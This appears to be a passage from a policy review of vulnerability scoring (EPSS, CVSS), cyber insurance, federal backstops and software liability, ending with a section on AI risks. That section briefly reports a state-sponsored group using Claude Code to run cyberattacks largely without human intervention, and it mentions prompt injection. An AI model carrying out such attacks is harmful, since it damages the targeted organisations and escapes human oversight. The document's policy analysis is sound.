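| US government list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

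The paper's main result is that version 3 scored 82 percent higher than version 2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises efficiency and coverage across all possible cut-offs. A perfect model scores 1. Version 3 scored 0.779, compared with 0.429 for version 2 and 0.051 for CVSS.

Empirical Security, where Jacobs and Roytman work, released the current version, the fifth, in June 2026. According to the company's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it covers more than 318,000 flaws and scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, 23 percent higher than version 4's 0.514. Version 3 scored 0.779, but on a different test, so its higher score does not mean that EPSS has become worse. The developers have since added new kinds of attack data, such as malware activity, and the score also depends on how rare attacks are in the test data.

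### Conflicting scores

A firm that consults several systems will get conflicting advice. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The four were CVSS, EPSS, a neural network model called the Exploitability Index, and a decision tree called SSVC, which recommends an action instead of giving a number. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

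Some of this disagreement is expected, because the four measure different things. A severe flaw may be of no interest to attackers, so CVSS and EPSS should often rank it differently. Disagreement between versions of CVSS is harder to justify, because both are meant to measure severity. Hellsten and colleagues, who modelled the network behind the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, found 113 flaws with scores in both version 2 and version 3. The two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. The component scores ranked the flaws in a similar order, so the main problem is with fixed cut-offs. The average score was 6.4 in version 2 and 7.6 in version 3, so a rule that starts at 7 would cover the average flaw only under version 3.

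### Missed attacks and closed data

A more serious criticism is that EPSS fails to predict important attacks. Koscinski and colleagues checked it against the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws with confirmed attacks. Of 1,226 flaws in the catalogue, only 19.9 percent had ever scored 0.5 or more on EPSS before CISA listed them, and 22.4 percent had no earlier score.

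The cut-off of 0.5 makes EPSS's performance look worse than it is. Attackers targeted about 4 percent of all flaws in December 2022, so a flaw with a score of 0.2 was about five times as likely as the average one to be attacked, and a sensible firm would have fixed it. Koscinski and colleagues also checked scores only once a month, which would miss a late rise. Attackers probably used some of the unscored flaws before anyone had published them, and EPSS covers only published flaws. CVSS gave high scores to 12 of the 13 exploited flaws in the Microsoft sample, but it also put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so it had high coverage and low efficiency.

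Even with a lower cut-off, EPSS misses many flaws that attackers use. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, calculated that a firm that repaired every flaw with a score of at least 10 percent would miss half of the KEV catalogue. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 percent would mean repairing nearly a quarter of the year's new flaws. The blog cites MongoBleed, a flaw in the MongoDB database that scored close to zero even though attackers were using it.

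The likely reason is that EPSS learns from sensors that mostly detect mass attacks over the internet. A spy who breaks into one ministry may never trigger these sensors. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, and added that the sensors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on industrial systems and medical devices. The KEV catalogue, by contrast, misses many flaws used in mass attacks. It held 866 flaws when the sensors were recording attacks on almost 8,000 in a single month. EPSS is therefore better suited to a firm mainly worried about indiscriminate attacks than to an organisation that foreign spies target, such as the Pentagon.

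A low score can also mislead a firm that is slow to make repairs. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probability of attack, p, into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). If a flaw's score stays at 3 percent, its chance of being attacked within a year is about 31 percent. They called the assumption of a steady score naive, but the calculation shows why a firm should not dismiss a small monthly figure.

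Anyone can download past EPSS scores, but FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code, so outsiders can only partly check EPSS. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon that developed SSVC as an alternative to CVSS, raised similar concerns about version 2. The developers reply that security companies guard their attack data closely and that EPSS turns it into scores everyone can use for free. Without EPSS, there would be no public forecast of this quality. But the main performance figures come from the developers' own tests, and Empirical Security also sells faster updates and support for EPSS.

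### Probability and damage

EPSS does not measure how much harm an attack would do. A flaw with a 2 percent chance of attack may deserve attention before one with a 40 percent chance if the first is in a hospital's ventilators and the second is in a lobby display. EPSS estimates the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, which is much higher than the chance of an attack on any one firm.

The 2019 paper similarly described EPSS as a measure of threat, not risk, because it includes nothing about a firm's assets or defences. In the equation from Romanosky's 2001 essay, EPSS helps estimate the threat, but the firm must still estimate the cost. The paper also warned against multiplying EPSS by CVSS. CVSS scores only rank flaws, so a flaw rated 8 is not twice as bad as one rated 4, and the product has no clear meaning. In 2026, Hellsten and colleagues nevertheless proposed such a formula,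 which they described as a rule of thumb that still needs testing.

Jacobs and colleagues recommended keeping the two numbers separate. They advised firms to repair flaws that are high on both first, postpone those that are low on both, and use knowledge of their own systems to decide about the rest. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, tested a stricter version on 28,377 flaws. Their rule selects flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then treats as urgent only those with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. It covered 85.6 percent of the exploited flaws, was 18 times as efficient as CVSS alone and cut urgent work by about 95 percent. The result is useful because the evidence of attacks came from security vendors' public reports, not from the sensors behind EPSS. However, the same reports may lead CISA to add flaws to the KEV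 catalogue, which would make any rule that uses the catalogue look better than it is.

### Flaws found by AI

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic advised security teams to fix everything in the KEV catalogue first, then use EPSS to rank the rest. Its Mythos model can find software flaws far faster than people can, and the company expected a surge of new ones. Ramy Houssaini of the internet company Cloudflare objected in CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), calling both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated". Houssaini argued that EPSS relies on 30 days of old data, while attackers with AI can exploit a new flaw within minutes.

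EPSS forecasts exploitation over a 30-day period, but its scores change daily. Even a daily score is too slow for an attack that begins minutes after disclosure. It is more useful for the backlog of older flaws, where a firm has time to choose which to fix first. Version 5's results from May 2026 are encouraging for the backlog, but they do not show how well it ranks flaws on their first day.

Ed Bellis, the chief executive of Empirical Security, argued that automation becomes more valuable as the number of flaws grows. NIST has had to limit how many flaws it analyses for its database because people do the analysis, whereas EPSS can score every CVE. This advantage is limited because EPSS has used details from that database as inputs. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the developers added a backup source for those details in 2025.

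The developers agree that a global score is not enough. In *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, Empirical Security explains that EPSS contains no information about which of a firm's machines attackers can reach or which matter most to the business. Many flaws in a firm's own applications and settings also have no CVE, so they get no score. Roytman proposes building local models from each organisation's own data, and Empirical Security sells such models.

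## Who should bear the cost of cyber losses?

A firm that repairs the right flaws first will still suffer some losses and will usually pay for most of them itself. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites an estimate that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that amount. Romanosky has studied three ways to shift such costs: private insurance, government support for insurers, and legal liability for software makers.

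### Insurers

Cyber insurance pays for a firm's own losses, such as sales lost while its systems are down, and for its liabilities to others, such as legal claims after a data breach. Pain and Romanosky put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion in 2025, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013.

Romanosky, Lillian Ablon, Andreas Kuehn and Therese Jones studied how insurers write policies and price cyber risk in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019). To assess an applicant's risk before offering cover, a process called underwriting, insurers rely heavily on questionnaires in which applicants describe their own security. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who contributed to Pain and Romanosky's report, cites the 2019 study to support the point that these forms often understate technical features that matter to the risk.

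A form may also reveal little about how a firm's staff behave. In July 2025 RAND published a report on ways to assess and reduce cyber risk from human factors. RAND notes that firms concentrate on technical fixes even though behaviour and company culture are also critical.

Pain and Romanosky argue that insurance can improve security as well as pay for losses. An insurer can refuse applicants with poor protection, as Allianz did with an airport that had weak backups and did not require a second proof of identity for remote access. Insurers also scan their customers' systems and warn them of new vulnerabilities, as they did in March 2024 with one in Citrix software. After an attack, they provide investigators and lawyers, often below the market rate. Small firms probably gain the most from this help because they seldom have such specialists.

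The need for insurance has grown. Pain and Romanosky put the median annual loss at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. They also report that in the United States, Canada and Britain, payouts to insured small and mid-sized firms came to nearly 70 percent of the average incident cost. But only about 10 percent of small and mid-sized firms worldwide have a policy. If uninsured firms suffer similar losses, insurers pay for only about 7 percent of these firms' total losses.

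The evidence that insurance improves security is weaker than the evidence that it pays claims. In a survey from Delinea, which sells security products, 96 percent of companies had bought at least one such product before an insurer approved them, but a purchase does not prove that a firm suffers fewer attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, but firms that join a voluntary scheme may already be more careful.

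The publisher, the Geneva Association, also has an interest in the answer because its members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. Insurance company staff wrote several parts of the report. Pain and Romanosky describe the conclusions as their own, and they openly acknowledge that insurers still struggle to tell safer firms from riskier ones, which is the industry's main weakness.

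Ning studied US cyber insurance contracts sold between 2019 and 2022, using data from one of the largest insurance brokers. Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance. Applicants' answers about their own security helped to predict which of them obtained cover, but security scores from outside specialists did not. Small firms with better scores did not pay noticeably lower premiums. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping payouts, especially to large firms. Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance.

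A discount on a firm's insurance premium may be too small to change its behaviour. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a policy that pays at most $100,000. A $10,000 saving on its premium is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on better security.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, take a harsher view of cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that it helps companies cover their costs but does little to strengthen their security. They say most insurers set prices by revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its protection pays the same premium as before. Ning's results support their claim about pricing. Schwarcz and Wolff are less convincing on the conditions for getting cover, because a firm that adds a second login check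 to qualify for a policy improves its security whatever premium it pays.

In a keynote reported in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*, Romanosky urged insurers to find out which conditions work by combining data they already hold. Applications record which protections each customer had, and claims record who later suffered a loss. If customers with tested backups made fewer claims than otherwise similar customers, for instance, an insurer would have a reason to require tested backups.

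Claims records often contain little detail, and legal risk may be one reason. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident in case people suing the policyholder obtain them. Pain and Romanosky describe the same problem among specialists who respond to attacks, some of whom have a reason not to write formal reports.

With Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Mingyan Liu, Romanosky also modelled an insurer that could cover both a service provider and the provider's customers. Better security at the provider would prevent claims from both, so the insurer would cover them all if it could give the provider enough reason to improve. According to Pain and Romanosky, insurers have not yet used this kind of contract.

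### A federal backstop

A flaw in Windows or a failure at a large cloud provider could affect customers everywhere at once, whereas an insurer that covers homes in Florida and Ohio can expect a hurricane to damage only some of them. Insurers therefore keep limits on cyber coverage low and usually exclude acts of war, state-sponsored attacks and failures of power or telecoms networks. Investors also want compensation for the uncertainty, which raises premiums.

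A federal backstop is a government promise to pay part of insured losses too large for private insurers. Suppose insurers agreed to pay the first $20 billion of a disaster and the government 80 percent of the rest. In a $50 billion disaster, the government would pay $24 billion and insurers $26 billion. Without the promise, insurers might refuse to cover such an event.

Romanosky was the lead author of RAND's *Insuring Catastrophic Cyber Risk* (June 2025), which examines possible federal responses. According to the report, the limits of the private market "present sufficient justification for exploring the options" for federal support (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*). The researchers also proposed a federal repository of data on cyber incidents.

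The CrowdStrike outage suggests why this caution makes sense. If insurers covered 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion loss, they paid between $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion, which is at most 7 percent of a year's premiums. The market could absorb that, though partly because it covered so little of the damage. The case for a backstop depends on the risk of a much larger event, and nobody knows how likely one is. A repository would help insurers model such an event, but records of past incidents are a limited guide because none has been on that scale.

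The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, called for the government to go further and create a federal programme of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It argued that this would reduce insurers' cost of capital and let them cover more companies.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the programme was a useful model but a poor fit for cyber losses. It pays only after the government certifies a terrorist attack with losses above a set threshold. According to Agency Checklists, that has never happened, whereas cyber losses occur every day and seldom involve terrorism. FDD therefore recommended a separate programme. The terrorism insurance law expires in 2027, but CyberScoop put the real deadline for renewing it at the end of 2026 because of how insurance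 contracts work.

FDD's argument about everyday losses is weaker than the argument about catastrophes. Private insurers can already cover routine attacks. Cheaper capital would bring in more customers only if price is keeping them away, and price is only part of the problem. In a British survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 36 percent of small and mid-sized firms called the cost prohibitive, but unclear or limited advice from brokers put off 31 percent.

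The usual objection to a backstop is that it would make everyone less careful. AM Best's *Geneva Association Says Public Backstop May Be Necessary for Major Cyber Events* (2023) describes an earlier report in which the association acknowledged that a backstop might encourage lax security among policyholders, weaken insurers' reasons to promote precautions and lead criminals to demand larger ransoms. The association still thought being unprepared was riskier, though its members would benefit from the government's money. A study by R Street (2016), another Washington think tank, examined whether public support would also displace private insurers.

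The government could reduce the first danger by supporting only policies that require basic precautions. It would then have to decide which precautions to require, the same difficulty Romanosky raised about safety regulation in 2019. Schwarcz and Wolff add that it is unclear which events the government would consider catastrophic, or what it would ask of insurers in return.

Governments may end up paying even without a formal scheme. In 2025, a cyberattack cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover £50 million a week in lost production, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support it. A government that sets its terms before an attack can at least ask for better security in return, when it can still help.

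### Software makers

Insurance and government support spread losses but do little to make software less faulty. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that users bear most of the harm when software fails, so its maker gains by releasing it early and has little reason to spend more on quality control. Romanosky studied the same kind of externality in data breaches, where the firm that loses the data is in the software maker's position.

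Biczók and colleagues propose a remedy centred on software liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm caused by defects in a product. Their framework has legal, technical and financial components. Liability would need all three because a court needs a rule for deciding when a maker must pay, investigators need a way to trace a loss to a particular defect, and the maker needs money or insurance to pay the claim. Some of the components already exist, while others would have to be redesigned or created.

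The framework relies mainly on the market and voluntary participation, with regulation as support. This should make it easier to introduce than a compulsory scheme. But the makers of the worst software have the least reason to volunteer for liability, unless their customers insist on it or the law gives them something in exchange.

Biczók and colleagues analyse what would have happened in the CrowdStrike outage if their framework had been in force. The outage is a good test because existing contracts left so much of the loss with customers. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, said it would seek $500 million. According to The Star's *Who's liable for tech glitches that upend a company's operations?* (2024), CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that the case could proceed.

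Such a limit can discourage care. Suppose extra testing costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million outage by one percentage point. The testing is worth the money because it prevents an expected loss of $5 million. But if the maker's liability is capped at $10 million, the testing saves the maker only $100,000 in expected liability. The contract therefore gives the maker little reason to pay for the testing, though it may still do so to protect its reputation.

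The precaution might have cost CrowdStrike little. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argued that the failure would not have been major if the company had sent the update to 1 percent of its users first, then 10 percent, then everyone.

In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*, Musser (2025) explains why most American proposals for software liability would not have covered the CrowdStrike outage. They make a developer liable only if someone exploits a vulnerability, and the outage was caused by an ordinary bug in an update, not by an attacker. Musser compares it with NotPetya, a 2017 attack in which Russian-backed hackers hid malicious code in accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. Each incident caused losses of about $10 billion. Linkos Group almost certainly could not have stopped the hackers, yet most proposals would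 expose it to lawsuits and not CrowdStrike.

Musser has three further objections to basing liability on vulnerabilities:

- Engineers cannot always determine whether a bug is a vulnerability.
- Courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for harm that criminals cause, especially if the company would owe nothing for carelessly causing the same harm itself.
- Developers would have a reason to rush out faulty repairs for low-risk vulnerabilities, including the kind that EPSS scores suggest users could safely leave for later.

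These objections are weaker against Biczók and colleagues than against the proposals Musser has in mind. Biczók and colleagues write about software problems in general, covering both safety and security, and their main example is an outage that no attacker caused. But the restriction to vulnerabilities is meant to stop one mistake from ruining a company, so a framework that covers every kind of defect needs some other limit.

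Musser proposes limiting who can sue. A developer would owe a duty only to those with whom it has a contract or something close to one, much as a lawyer can be liable to a client for malpractice. Delta could then sue CrowdStrike, but a passenger stranded by a cancelled flight could not. This would make developers' liability more predictable, but it would leave part of the externality in place, since people outside the contract would still bear their own losses.

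Lipner (2024) agrees that responsibility should move from users to software makers but considers lawsuits the wrong method. He would instead have makers be open about how they develop their software. Mainiero, interviewed by The Star after the outage, feared that liability would slow useful repairs by making vendors reluctant to update their customers' software remotely. Musser fears the opposite, that vendors would rush. Who is right probably depends on what developers are liable for. A developer liable only for vulnerabilities has a reason to hurry, while one liable only for faulty updates has a reason to wait. A duty that covers both would at least make the developer weigh one risk against the other.

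### AI risks

Biczók and colleagues also discuss what their framework means for emerging AI risks. AI models are software, and Musser notes that a general law on software liability would apply to AI developers too.

Pain and Romanosky treat AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to write malicious code and convincing personal messages, and to search for weaknesses automatically. Pain and Romanosky cite an operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out attacks largely without human intervention. Defenders can use AI to detect intrusions, analyse vulnerabilities and respond faster. Firms that adopt AI also face new kinds of attack, such as prompt injection, in which carefully worded input changes how a model behaves. Some insurers have begun to cover AI risks, including interference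 with a firm's training data.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance will make AI safer. If the law made AI companies pay for the harm their models cause, the companies would buy insurance, and premiums would shape the companies' incentives. Insurers would probably base premiums on a company's size and industry, as they do for cyber risk, because they have little data on AI harms and few ways to judge a company's safety. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one malfunction could bring claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm before losses occur.

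Their argument also applies to the liability framework of Biczók and colleagues. A software maker that faces lawsuits will insure itself, and if its premium depends on revenue, better testing will not lower the premium. The maker would still have to pay any losses above the policy's limit, so it would have some incentive to test, though a weaker one.

Insurers can also insist on precautions, but this works best when they know which ones to require. In cybersecurity, they can ask for a second login check or tested backups. This is harder for AI systems because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, there is no comparable agreement on how to secure them.

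Some insurers and start-ups are more hopeful. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the question, describes several young firms competing to help insurers price AI risk. Better tools may also make cyber insurance a more encouraging precedent for insuring AI risk. Pain and Romanosky cite a study in which machine learning made insurers 18 percent better at separating high-risk small firms from low-risk ones and cut assessment time from two weeks to less than a day.

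California has moved closer to the approach that Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) prefer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they explain that the state's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some AI companies liable for harm. A year later he signed a law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.
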